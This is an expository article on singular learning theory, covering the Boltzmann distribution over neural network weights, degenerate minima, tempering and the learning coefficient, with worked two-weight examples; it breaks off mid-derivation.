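# The Boltzmann distribution over loss in singular learning theory, and which solutions training selects

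## Loss, likelihood and the weights that leave a model unchanged

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that studies models in which many different parameter settings give the same predictions. Much of classical statistics assumes that different settings give different predictions. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe founded the theory in the late 1990s, and neural networks are now its main application. Its central object is a probability distribution over all of a model's parameter settings, in which a setting's probability falls exponentially as its error on the data grows. Engineers train networks by starting from a random setting and changing it in many small steps that reduce the error, rather than by drawing from this distribution. How well the distribution describes the outcome of those steps is an open question, and it bears on why trained networks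 predict well on new data.

A neural network computes a function $f(x, w)$ of an input $x$ and adjustable numbers $w$, called its weights. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of other weights, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to every coordinate of the result. If the network has $d$ weights, each setting of them is a point in a $d$-dimensional weight space.

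A loss measures how badly a model with weights $w$ fits the data. Given $n$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and a penalty $\ell_i(w)$ for the error on example $i$, the empirical loss $L_n(w)$ is the average penalty. The population loss $L(w)$ is the expected penalty on a fresh example from the same source. At any fixed $w$, the empirical loss approaches the population loss as $n$ grows. Nobody can compute $L$ for real data without knowing the source exactly, so training uses $L_n$. The theory is mostly about the shape of $L$. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, told Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that the population loss is the one whose geometry matters.

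Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeating the step $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L_n(w)$. The gradient $\nabla L_n$ collects the slopes of the loss along each weight, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Since a gradient over all $n$ examples is expensive, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes a random batch of $B$ examples each time:

$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{\eta}{B} \sum_{i \in \text{batch}} \nabla \ell_i(w).$$

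Averaged over all possible batches this equals the full step. A single batch misses by some random amount, the gradient noise.

### From loss to likelihood

The usual loss functions have a reading in terms of probability. Suppose the model assigns a probability $p(y|x,w)$ to each possible output, and let the penalty be $-\log p(y_i|x_i,w)$, the log-loss. Multiplying the average by $n$ turns it back into a sum, and a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product:

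$$nL_n(w) = -\sum_{i=1}^n \log p(y_i|x_i,w) = -\log \prod_{i=1}^n p(y_i|x_i,w).$$

For independent examples, the product is the likelihood, the probability that the model with weights $w$ gives to all the observed outputs $D_n$ together. Hence $p(D_n|w) = \exp(-nL_n(w))$, where $L_n(w)$ is the average log-loss. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) write the likelihood this way in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*. For example, if the model gives two outputs probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4, the average log-loss is about 1.04. The likelihood is then $e^{-2 \times 1.04}$, or about 1/8, which matches the product of 1/2 and 1/4.

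For a classifier, log-loss is cross-entropy. For a model that predicts $M$ real numbers, we can assume that the true output is the prediction plus Gaussian noise of variance one. Then $nL_n(w)$ equals $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \lVert y_i - f(x_i,w)\rVert^2$ plus the constant $\frac{nM}{2}\log 2\pi$, so minimising squared error is equivalent to maximising likelihood. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) treats cross-entropy and squared error as negative log-likelihoods for this reason.

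Once the loss is a likelihood, Bayes' rule applies to the weights. Let the prior $\varphi(w)$ be a distribution over weights before any data come in. The distribution after the data, the posterior, is

$$p(w|D_n) = \frac{\varphi(w)\, e^{-nL_n(w)}}{Z_n}, \qquad Z_n = \int \varphi(w)\, e^{-nL_n(w)}\, dw,$$

which has the exponential form of a Boltzmann distribution in physics, with $nL_n$ in the place of energy. The factor $n$ makes it sharp. If two settings have equal prior density and their losses differ by 0.01, then after 1,000 examples the better one has about 22,000 times the posterior density of the other. "Learning" in Bayesian statistics means this reweighting of all settings as examples accumulate. Murfet warned Filan against confusing it with training by SGD, which moves a single setting around.

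### An example with two weights

Let a model predict $f(x) = w_1 w_2 x$, with the Gaussian noise described above, and let the true answer be zero for every input, so that the observed outputs are pure noise. This is a network with one hidden neuron and no nonlinearity: $w_1$ carries the input to the neuron and $w_2$ carries the neuron's value to the output. The population loss exceeds its minimum by $\frac{1}{2}E[x^2]\,w_1^2w_2^2$. For inputs with a mean square of 2, the excess is

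$$K(w) = L(w) - \min L = w_1^2 w_2^2.$$

*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, introduces singular models with the same function. The function is zero whenever either weight is zero, so its minima form the two coordinate axes, which cross at the origin.

The curvature of the loss changes along these lines. The matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, is

$$\nabla^2 K = \begin{pmatrix} 2w_2^2 & 4w_1w_2 \\ 4w_1w_2 & 2w_1^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

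On the line $w_2 = 0$, the loss is constant along the line and has curvature $2w_1^2$ across it. This curvature shrinks towards the crossing, where every second derivative is zero. The loss still rises if both weights move away from the crossing, but along the diagonal $w_1 = w_2 = t$ it equals $t^4$, whose second derivative is zero at $t = 0$. A minimum is degenerate if it has zero curvature in at least one direction, so every minimum in this example is degenerate. The crossing is more degenerate than the others because its curvature is zero in every direction.

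For a finite sample, the minima of $L_n$ lie where $w_1w_2$ equals the best-fitting slope, which typically differs from zero by order $1/\sqrt{n}$ because of noise. These minima form a hyperbola that lies near the two lines and approaches them as $n$ grows.

### Regular and singular models

Statisticians call a model regular if it meets two conditions. Different weights must give different predictions (the model is then identifiable), and the Fisher information matrix must be positive definite at every $w$. The entries of that matrix are

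$$I(w)_{ij} = E\!\left[\frac{\partial \log p(y|x,w)}{\partial w_i}\,\frac{\partial \log p(y|x,w)}{\partial w_j}\right],$$

with the expectation over inputs and over the model's own outputs. It measures how strongly small changes in the weights alter the predicted distribution. If it is not positive definite, there is a direction in which the weights can move with no first-order effect on the predictions. A model that breaks either condition is singular.

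Ordinary linear regression is regular. The two-weight model breaks both conditions: the settings (2, 3) and (1, 6) make identical predictions, and its Fisher matrix,

$$I(w) = 2\begin{pmatrix} w_2^2 & w_1w_2 \\ w_1w_2 & w_1^2\end{pmatrix},$$

has determinant zero everywhere. Usage varies somewhat between authors. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) applies the two words to a model at a single setting of its weights. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, applies them to a model together with the distribution its data come from, and counts the pair as regular if $L$ has a single minimum with positive curvature in every direction.

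One can tell from a neural network's architecture alone that it is singular. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes two of the reasons. Exchanging two neurons in a layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. So does multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by some $\alpha > 0$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $\alpha$, if scaling the nonlinearity's input by $\alpha$ also scales its output by $\alpha$, as it does for the ReLU, $\max(0, z)$. Exchanges are a fairly minor problem for the classical theory because they give a layer of $N$ neurons up to $N!$ copies of each solution, and each copy could still be the minimum of its own bowl-shaped region of the loss. Rescaling is a bigger problem because it produces continuous curves of equivalent weights.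 According to Murfet and colleagues, the Fisher matrix of a feedforward ReLU network is degenerate at every nontrivial setting of the weights.

The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) attributes a significant part of the redundancy in networks to symmetries of this sort. In the conversation with Filan, Murfet says he cares about singular models because different regions of weight space have different amounts and kinds of degeneracy. If the symmetries were the same everywhere, one could treat each family of equivalent weights as a single point and go back to the classical theory. In a simple case from Levine, a neuron's incoming weights can take any value if all its outgoing weights are zero, but this freedom disappears as soon as an outgoing weight is nonzero. In the two-weight model, $w_1$ is free in the same way on the line $w_2 = 0$, as is $w_2$ on the line $w_1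 = 0$. Where the lines cross, either weight can move, but not both at once.

### Why counting parameters fails

The posterior of a regular model has a simple form for large $n$. Let $\hat w$ be the setting that minimises $L_n$. The slope there is zero, so the first term that matters in an expansion around it is quadratic:

$$nL_n(w) \approx nL_n(\hat w) + \frac{n}{2}(w-\hat w)^{\top} H\, (w-\hat w),$$

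where $H$ is the Hessian of $L_n$ at $\hat w$. Exponentiating the negative of this gives a Gaussian bell around $\hat w$, whose width shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ in every direction. The integral of a Gaussian has a closed form, and so

$$Z_n \approx \varphi(\hat w)\, e^{-nL_n(\hat w)} \left(\frac{2\pi}{n}\right)^{d/2} (\det H)^{-1/2},$$

$$-\log Z_n \approx nL_n(\hat w) + \frac{d}{2}\log n + \text{constant}.$$

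The two terms that grow with $n$ make up the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard score for comparing models, in which a lower value is better. Each weight adds $\frac{1}{2}\log n$ to the score. Levine's geometric explanation is that the posterior ends up in a ball of radius about $n^{-1/2}$, which holds a fraction of the prior of order $n^{-d/2}$.

The formula fails if $H$ has even one zero eigenvalue, because it then divides by zero. In the two-weight model, $d/2 = 1$, so the formula gives a penalty of $\log n$. Around a point on the line $w_2 = 0$ far from the crossing, however, the data determine only $w_2$, so the posterior narrows in one direction and the penalty is $\frac{1}{2}\log n$. Counting curved directions instead of weights would fix this case, but the crossing has no curved directions, so the effective number of parameters there would be zero. The tutorial *DSLT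 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* calls that answer ridiculous, because the loss is plainly not constant there. The quadratic approximation at the crossing is flat, so under it no amount of data would rule out any weights. The real posterior does narrow along the diagonal, where the likelihood behaves like $e^{-nt^4}$, with a width of order $n^{-1/4}$. No Gaussian centred on the crossing has that shape. The correct replacement for $d/2$ is the learning coefficient, which comes from volumes of weight space and not from curvature.

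The error is large for large networks. By the BIC, a neural network with $d$ in the millions or more would be a poor choice for almost any task. Murfet and colleagues object that this conclusion rests on a "serious mathematical error", because the BIC's derivation covers only regular models. Watanabe writes that in deep learning the Hessian's rank is far smaller than $d$ around the weights that training finds, so the degeneracy is not limited to a few points.

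### A thermal distribution over networks

Physicists were studying this distribution well before singular learning theory existed. *Statistical mechanics of complex neural systems and high dimensional data* (2013) credits Gardner with applying statistical mechanics directly to the space of a network's weights, treating the training examples like the frozen-in disorder in a material. Levin, Tishby and Solla, in *A Statistical Approach to Learning and Generalization in Layered Neural Networks* (1990), required that minimising error be equivalent to maximising likelihood, and obtained a Gibbs distribution (another name for the Boltzmann distribution) over networks of one architecture. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby, in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (1992), reached the same distribution by assuming that training is itself random, with a temperature. Leen and Moody cast doubt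 on that assumption almost at once. In *Weight Space Probability Densities in Stochastic Learning*, they studied the long-run distribution of weights under learning rules that update on one random example at a time, and found that it is not in general a Gibbs distribution in the loss. Watanabe studied the Bayesian posterior rather than the dynamics of training, in the case where the best weights form a set with crossings and other singular points. In *Algebraic Analysis for Non-Regular Learning Machines* (1999), he used algebraic analysis to prove how the logarithm of the normalising integral behaves on average for large $n$. He then showed that the constants in the result can be calculated using resolution of singularities, a theorem of algebraic geometry. His worked example was the network $a\tanh(bx) + c\tanh(dx)$, which is only slightly larger than the two-weight model and again has a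 target of zero.

### The choice among good fits

The posterior spreads probability over every setting that fits, whereas a training run ends at one of them. In the two-weight model, $w_1^2 - w_2^2$ never changes during a run if the steps are very small and follow the steepest descent of $K$. A run from (2, 1) therefore stops at $(\sqrt{3}, 0)$, and only runs that begin with weights of equal size approach the crossing. The starting point determines which minimum the run reaches, but every minimum of $K$ computes the same function. Levine cites a result of Zhang and colleagues that a two-layer network with only $2n + k$ weights can fit any labels on $n$ points in $k$ dimensions, including random labels. In a large network, settings that agree on all the training examples, and so have the same training loss, can therefore disagree almost everywhere else. Among the weights that fit the data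 about equally well, which does training reach?

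## The Boltzmann distribution over loss and its identity with the Bayesian posterior

One possible answer is that training reaches each region of weight space about as often as a draw from the posterior would. To examine it, we need a distribution slightly more general than the posterior, with one extra number in the exponent. For a prior $\varphi(w)$, a dataset $D_n$ of $n$ examples and a number $\beta > 0$, the Boltzmann distribution over loss is

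$$p_\beta(w|D_n) = \frac{\varphi(w)\,e^{-n\beta L_n(w)}}{Z_n(\beta)}, \qquad Z_n(\beta) = \int \varphi(w)\,e^{-n\beta L_n(w)}\,dw.$$

The inverse temperature $\beta$ sets how heavily the distribution penalises loss. The integral $Z_n(\beta)$, called the partition function, makes the probabilities add up to one. It cancels when we compare two settings, so their relative probability depends only on their prior densities and the difference between their losses.

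With log-loss and $\beta = 1$, this is exactly the Bayesian posterior. Since the likelihood $p(D_n|w)$ is then $e^{-nL_n(w)}$, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(w|D_n) = \frac{\varphi(w)\,p(D_n|w)}{\int \varphi(w')\,p(D_n|w')\,dw'} = \frac{\varphi(w)\,e^{-nL_n(w)}}{Z_n(1)} = p_1(w|D_n).$$

The identity holds for any $n$ and for both singular and regular models. It does not require the model or the prior to be correct. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, calls both "fictional candidates" that a statistician has to check against the data.

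For other values of $\beta$, the exponential equals the likelihood raised to the power $\beta$, and statisticians call the resulting distribution a tempered or fractional posterior. Setting $\beta = 2$ has the same effect as counting every example twice. With squared error, the tempered posterior is also an ordinary posterior under a different assumption about noise, because $\exp(-\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_i \lVert y_i - f(x_i,w)\rVert^2)$ is, up to a constant, the likelihood for Gaussian noise of variance $1/\beta$. This equivalence usually doesn't hold for a classifier, because the powers $p(y|x,w)^\beta$ don't sum to one over the possible labels and the normalizing factor depends on $w$.

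The posterior approaches the prior as $\beta \to 0$ (*Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models*, 2026), and Watanabe identifies $\beta = \infty$ with maximum likelihood.

### Losses without a likelihood

The definition also works if $L_n$ is not a log-loss. Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, allow any loss, such as the fraction of examples a classifier gets wrong, and call the resulting distribution a Gibbs posterior. It is a probability distribution over weights as long as $Z_n(\beta)$ is finite and positive. But Bayes' rule requires a likelihood, so it no longer gives a reason to believe these probabilities.

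Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, offer a different justification, in which the distribution expresses beliefs about which setting minimises the population loss. Their central requirement is coherence, which means that updating on one example and then another must give the same beliefs as updating on both at once. The exponential form is coherent because $e^{-\ell_1}e^{-\ell_2} = e^{-(\ell_1+\ell_2)}$, and they argue from decision theory that no other rule is acceptable. A $\beta$ that varies with $n$ breaks coherence because each new example then changes the weight of all the earlier ones.

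For a general loss, the distribution depends on the scale of the loss. Multiplying the loss by 100 has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by 100, so measuring errors in percent instead of fractions gives a much sharper distribution at the same $\beta$. Log-loss avoids this problem because it is defined from the model's probabilities, and $\beta = 1$ recovers those probabilities unchanged. For other losses, someone has to choose $\beta$, and Bissiri and colleagues discuss several ways to do so.

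Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, needs such an extension. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) replace log-loss with regret, the shortfall of a policy's expected reward from the best achievable. Their data are records of the program's behaviour, each produced by the weights it had at the time. Treating $e^{-\text{cost}}$ as a likelihood therefore works directly only for the weights that produced the data. To evaluate other weights, they multiply the cost of each record by the ratio of the record's probability under the new weights to its probability under the old ones. The average of these reweighted costs, $G_n(w)$, estimates the regret, and the distribution is again proportional to $\varphi(w)\,e^{-n\beta G_n(w)}$.

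### Energy, temperature and the partition function

In physics, a system whose surroundings have temperature $T$ occupies a state of energy $E$ with probability proportional to $e^{-E/k_BT}$, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. States of low energy are more probable, and this preference weakens as the temperature rises. Watanabe translates the vocabulary as follows:

| Statistical mechanics | Learning theory | Symbol |
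|---|---|---|
| observable | weights | $w$ |
| random interaction | training data | $D_n$ |
| energy (the Hamiltonian) | minus log-likelihood | $nL_n(w)$ |
| weight of a state | prior | $\varphi(w)$ |
| equilibrium state | posterior | $p_\beta(w\mid D_n)$ |
| partition function | marginal likelihood | $Z_n(\beta)$ |
| free energy | free energy | $F_n(\beta)$ |

The random interaction is the frozen-in disorder of a material, such as the random but unchanging forces between atoms in a spin glass, a kind of magnetic material. Watanabe's review defines the free energy as $-\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z$, while *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) uses $F_n(\beta) = -\log Z_n(\beta)$, which is simpler for comparing probabilities. The two definitions agree at $\beta = 1$.

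At $\beta = 1$ the partition function is the average of the likelihood over the prior, which is the probability that the model and prior together assign to the data. The name "marginal likelihood" strictly applies only in this case. For any $\beta$, restricting the integral to a region of weight space and dividing by the full integral gives the probability of that region.

For a fixed dataset, $n$ and $\beta$ affect the distribution only through their product. LaMont and Wiggins (2017), in *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference*, therefore treat $n$ as the inverse temperature, though they note that at least one other choice has been proposed. With few examples, many parameter settings remain plausible, much as a hot system visits many states. Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023), in *Learning Capacity*, also treat $n$ as the inverse temperature but call this a "pattern matching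 exercise".

The analogy is imperfect because cooling a material does not change the energies of its states, whereas a new example changes $L_n$. The partition function makes the difference visible. Differentiating with respect to $\beta$ gives

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\bigl(-\log Z_n(\beta)\bigr) = E_\beta[nL_n(w)],$$

where $E_\beta$ is the average over $p_\beta$. This is $n$ times the expected training loss. Adding an example at $\beta = 1$ instead gives

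$$-\log Z_{n+1}(1) + \log Z_n(1) = -\log \int p(y_{n+1}|x_{n+1},w)\,p(w|D_n)\,dw,$$

which is the log-loss of the posterior's averaged prediction on an example that it has not yet taken into account. So a change in $\beta$ measures performance on the training data, and a change in $n$ measures performance on new data.

### One good setting against a thousand slightly worse ones

Suppose that there are only 1,001 possible settings, all with the same prior probability. One has a loss of 0.10 and each of the others has a loss of 0.11. The thousand together hold

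$$\frac{1000\,e^{-0.11n\beta}}{e^{-0.10n\beta}} = 1000\,e^{-0.01n\beta}$$

times the probability of the single best setting. At $n\beta = 100$ this is $1000/e$, or about 368. At $n\beta = 1000$ it is about 0.045, and the best setting alone holds 96% of the total. The two sides are equal when $0.01n\beta = \log 1000$, which puts the switch at $n\beta \approx 691$.

The setting with loss 0.10 is more probable than any other single setting at every temperature, by a factor of $e$ at $n\beta = 100$. A random draw from the distribution at $n\beta = 100$ would still almost never return it, because the thousand worse settings are together far more probable. A real network's weight space is continuous, so the volume of a set of weights replaces the count of settings, and that volume depends on how much excess loss one tolerates.

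### Expected loss plus distance from the prior

The switch reflects a trade-off that the distribution makes optimally. To state it, we need a measure of how far a distribution $q$ over weights lies from the prior. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\varphi) = \int q(w)\log\frac{q(w)}{\varphi(w)}\,dw.$$

It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It grows as $q$ concentrates on settings to which the prior gave little probability. The Boltzmann distribution is the $q$ that minimises

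$$E_q[L_n(w)] + \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\varphi).$$

The proof consists of writing out the divergence of $q$ from the Boltzmann distribution itself:

$$\begin{aligned} \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\beta) &= \int q(w)\log\frac{q(w)\,Z_n(\beta)}{\varphi(w)\,e^{-n\beta L_n(w)}}\,dw \\ &= \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\varphi) + n\beta\,E_q[L_n(w)] + \log Z_n(\beta). \end{aligned}$$

Dividing by $n\beta$ and rearranging gives

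$$E_q[L_n(w)] + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\varphi)}{n\beta} = -\frac{\log Z_n(\beta)}{n\beta} + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\beta)}{n\beta}.$$

Only the last term on the right depends on $q$. It is never negative and is zero only when $q = p_\beta$, so the minimum value is the free energy divided by $n\beta$.

In the example with 1,001 settings, putting all the probability on the best one gives a divergence of $\log 1001$, about 6.91, while spreading it evenly over the other thousand gives only 0.001. At $n\beta = 100$, the totals are 0.169 for the best setting and 0.110 for the thousand, so spreading out is better. At $n\beta = 1000$, they are 0.1069 and 0.1100, so concentrating is better. The Boltzmann distribution puts some probability on both groups, and its total at $n\beta = 1000$ is slightly lower still, at 0.10686 compared with 0.10691 for the best setting alone.

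Wang and Yang describe the KL term as a complexity penalty relative to the prior. Complexity here means how narrowly a distribution concentrates on certain weights compared with the prior. Whether a low KL term corresponds to a simple function in the everyday sense depends on how weights map to functions.

One might ask whether some other penalty would serve as well. *The Bayesian Learning Rule Beyond KL Geometry* (2026) contains a short proof that none does, if the penalty may not depend on the loss. Absorb $n\beta$ into the loss and call the result $\ell$. Suppose that a penalty $D(q,\varphi)$ satisfies

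$$-\log\int\varphi(w)\,e^{-\ell(w)}\,dw \le E_q[\ell(w)] + D(q,\varphi)$$

for every loss, with equality at the Boltzmann distribution. Given any $q$, choose the loss $\ell = -\log(q/\varphi)$. Its Boltzmann distribution is $q$ itself, and the left side is zero because $q$ integrates to one. Equality then requires $D(q,\varphi) = E_q[\log(q/\varphi)]$, which is the KL divergence.

### Tempering

Tempering means changing $\beta$ while keeping the dataset fixed. In the example above, with 1,000 data points, the distribution favours the best setting at $\beta = 1$ and the thousand at $\beta = 0.1$, switching near $\beta = 0.69$. Watanabe proves that the expected training loss falls as $\beta$ rises, because the derivative of $E_\beta[nL_n]$ is minus the variance of $nL_n$. In physics the variance of the energy determines a material's specific heat, and *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat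 in Bayesian Learning* (2025) adds this correspondence to the dictionary. The divergence from the prior rises with $\beta$. If a higher $\beta$ lowered both the expected loss and the divergence, the new distribution would also have been better at the old $\beta$, but the old distribution was already the minimiser there.

One value of $\beta$ is particularly common in singular learning theory. Since $F_n(0) = 0$, integrating the derivative gives

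$$F_n(1) = \int_0^1 E_\beta[nL_n(w)]\,d\beta,$$

and so there is a temperature between the two limits at which the expected value of $nL_n$ equals the free energy. Watanabe shows that it is unique and that it approaches $\beta = 1/\log n$ for large $n$. One can then estimate the free energy from samples at a single temperature, instead of covering the whole range. For 1,000 examples this $\beta$ is about 0.14.

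The mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob proposes sweeping through all temperatures. In *Memorization-generalization in practice*, he describes tempering as gradually trading performance for entropy, meaning a larger range of acceptable weights. He pictures a trained network as a collection of circuits, each of which does one part of the computation. Suppose that a circuit lowers the loss by $\delta$, but only a fraction $e^{-c}$ of the otherwise acceptable weights implement it. By the same arithmetic as for the thousand settings, where $\delta = 0.01$ and $c = \log 1000$, the distribution mostly keeps the circuit if $n\beta\delta > c$ and mostly loses it if $n\beta\delta < c$. Lowering $\beta$ therefore removes circuits in increasing order of efficiency, $\delta/c$.

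Vaintrob's main example, in *efficiency spectra and bucket of circuits cartoons*, is a network that learns to add two numbers modulo a prime. It can memorise individual sums and also develop circuits that help with every sum. A memorising circuit is simple but improves the answer for only one input, so it is less efficient than a general one. Vaintrob reports that in experiments with Nina Panickssery, tempering removed the memorised sums first, as this account predicts. He calls the picture a cartoon because real circuits depend on one another and fade gradually. Modular addition is an unusually clean task, and a language model may not divide into circuits so neatly.

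According to Vaintrob, tempering depends on a circuit's efficiency, whereas the order in which SGD learns circuits depends much more on their complexity. Training is therefore not simply tempering in reverse. In the modular addition network, for example, the memorising circuits are the first to appear during training and also the first to disappear under tempering. In a more extreme case, a circuit that computes the parity of a large set of bits (whether an odd number of them are ones) can be small and remove much of the loss, so a Boltzmann distribution at low temperature would favour it. Yet Vaintrob notes that for large enough sets, no training run of feasible length would find it.

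*Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2024) discusses the cold posterior effect, in which a posterior tempered with $\beta$ above one predicts new data better than the ordinary posterior does. This would be surprising if the model and prior were right, because averaging over the ordinary posterior would then give the best predictions on average. The paper raises the whole posterior, including the prior, to the power $\beta$, so the result differs from $p_\beta$ unless the prior is flat.

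### Distributions that are easy to confuse with it

Temperature is also a setting for generating text with language models. The model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score $z$, and the software picks a token with probability proportional to $e^{z/T}$. A low $T$ makes the text more predictable. This is also a Boltzmann distribution, but it is over tokens, with the weights held fixed.

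A Boltzmann machine is a network whose units switch on and off at random. Its weights are also fixed while it runs, and the Boltzmann distribution gives the probability of each pattern of active units. Watanabe lists Boltzmann machines among the singular models, so one can also define a posterior over their weights. The likelihood in that posterior contains the distribution over unit states.

A uniform distribution over all weights with zero training loss looks like a natural limit of the Boltzmann distribution. It has a sharp boundary, however, while Vaintrob notes that tempering imposes a soft exponential cutoff. Taking $\beta$ to infinity removes the tolerance for loss but does not usually make the distribution uniform. If the loss is the fraction of misclassified examples, the limit is the prior restricted to the weights that make no errors, provided the prior gives them some probability.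 That limit is uniform only if the prior is. For a smooth loss, the limit also depends on how fast the loss rises on either side of a minimum. In the two-weight model with excess loss $w_1^2w_2^2$ and a flat prior, integrating across the line $w_2 = 0$ at a given $w_1$ yields

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-n\beta w_1^2w_2^2}\,dw_2 = \frac{1}{|w_1|}\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{n\beta}}.$$

A short stretch of the line near $w_1 = 0.1$ thus gets ten times as much probability as an equally short stretch near $w_1 = 1$, although the loss is the same all along the line. Increasing $\beta$ does not change the ratio.

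The distribution of endpoints over many training runs depends on the starting weights, the learning rate and the order of the batches, as well as on the loss. Nor does $\beta$ represent the noise of SGD, to which some authors assign a separate temperature. The two-weight model illustrates how much the distribution of endpoints can differ from the Boltzmann distribution. If both starting weights are drawn from a standard Gaussian and each run follows the steepest descent of the excess loss in very small steps, $w_1^2 - w_2^2$ stays constant. A run therefore ends at a distance $\sqrt{|w_1^2 - w_2^2|}$ from the crossing, and only about 2% of runs end within 0.1 of it. With the same Gaussian as the prior and $n\beta = 10{,}000$, the Boltzmann distribution for this loss has about 18% of its probability where both weights are smaller than 0.1 in absolute value.

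Researchers sometimes use separately trained networks in place of samples from the posterior. Chen and colleagues did this to estimate the expected test loss under the Boltzmann distribution at various sample sizes. At each size they trained 100 networks, using five random starts for each of 20 training sets, and averaged their losses on held-out examples. Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard method for sampling a posterior, gave comparable estimates. This supports using trained networks to estimate average loss, but two distributions can have the same average loss while giving high probability to quite different weights.

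## How the volume of low-loss weights sets the probabilities

The loss enters the Boltzmann distribution only through the factor $e^{-n\beta L_n(w)}$, so if the prior is flat, two settings with the same loss have the same probability density, even if the loss around them differs. In the two-weight model, a short stretch of the line $w_2=0$ near $w_1=0.1$ is ten times as probable as an equally short stretch near $w_1=1$. This difference must come from settings just off the line, whose loss is slightly above the minimum. There are more of these settings near $w_1=0.1$ because the loss rises more slowly there.

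The exact minima have zero volume, just as a line has zero area, so a random draw lands on them with probability zero. To compare regions, we therefore measure the volume of weights in each one whose loss is within a small tolerance of the lowest loss.

### The volume of nearly optimal weights

Let $K(w) = L(w) - \min L$ be the excess population loss, as before. For a tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, define

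$$V(\varepsilon) = \int_{K(w)\le\varepsilon} \varphi(w)\,dw.$$

This is the prior probability of all weight settings whose excess loss is at most $\varepsilon$. With a flat prior, it is their ordinary volume, up to a constant factor. It usually goes to zero as $\varepsilon$ does, and the rate at which it does so is the important property.

If a single weight $w$ is uniform on the interval from −1 to 1 and $K = w^2$, the acceptable settings are those with $|w| \le \sqrt\varepsilon$, so $V(\varepsilon) = \varepsilon^{1/2}$. If $K = w^4$ instead, $V(\varepsilon) = \varepsilon^{1/4}$. At a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$, 1% of the interval is acceptable in the first case and 10% in the second. At $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$, the figures are 0.01% and 1%, so the ratio has grown from 10 to 100.

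For a regular model with $d$ weights, $K$ is close to $\frac12 (w-w_0)^\top H (w-w_0)$ near its single minimum $w_0$, where $H$ is the Hessian. The acceptable settings fill an ellipsoid whose half-axes are $\sqrt{2\varepsilon/h_i}$, with $h_i$ the eigenvalues of $H$. Multiplying the $d$ half-axes gives

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx \text{constant}\times\frac{\varepsilon^{d/2}}{\sqrt{\det H}}.$$

The curvature affects only the constant in front, and the number of weights sets the exponent.

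Watanabe proved that a law of nearly this form holds for singular models too, if $K$ is an analytic function (one that equals its Taylor series near every point) and the weights lie in a bounded region:

$$V(\varepsilon) \sim c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}(-\log\varepsilon)^{m-1} \quad\text{as } \varepsilon\to 0.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, a positive rational number that algebraic geometers call the real log canonical threshold (RLCT). The multiplicity $m$ is a whole number between 1 and $d$. The learning coefficient is $1/2$ for $w^2$, $1/4$ for $w^4$ and $d/2$ for a regular model, with $m=1$ in all three cases. A smaller $\lambda$ means nearly optimal weights are more plentiful at small tolerances.

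*DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* treats $2\lambda$ as the effective number of dimensions. If the loss is quadratic in $r$ of the $d$ weights and independent of the rest, then the volume $V$ shrinks as $\varepsilon^{r/2}$ and $2\lambda = r$. For the loss $w^4$, $2\lambda = 1/2$, because a quartic minimum restricts the weight less than a quadratic one does.

When $m=1$, halving a small tolerance multiplies $V$ by about $2^{-\lambda}$, so the exponent $\lambda$ is also the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights to half the error, as *The Local Learning Coefficient* points out. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) applies the same idea to compressing a model. For a regular model, one can lay a grid with spacing of about $1/\sqrt n$ over weight space and transmit the nearest grid point, which takes a message length of $\frac12\log n$ per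 weight. Degenerate models have larger sets of nearly optimal weights, so a shorter message is enough.

### From volumes to probabilities

To turn volumes into probabilities, we first ignore the noise in the data and use $L$ in place of $L_n$. The factor $e^{-n\beta\min L}$ is the same for all settings, so we can drop it and write

$$Z(n\beta) = \int \varphi(w)\,e^{-n\beta K(w)}\,dw.$$

Now group the settings by their excess loss. Those with $K$ between $t$ and $t+dt$ have prior probability $dV(t)$, and they all have the Boltzmann factor $e^{-n\beta t}$. Hence

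$$Z(n\beta) = \int_0^\infty e^{-n\beta t}\,dV(t) = n\beta\int_0^\infty e^{-n\beta t}\,V(t)\,dt,$$

where the second step is integration by parts. In the language of Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, $Z$ is the Laplace transform of the state density $V'(t)$. For large $n\beta$, the exponential suppresses everything except small $t$, so we can insert the law for $V$. Substituting $t = s/(n\beta)$ gives

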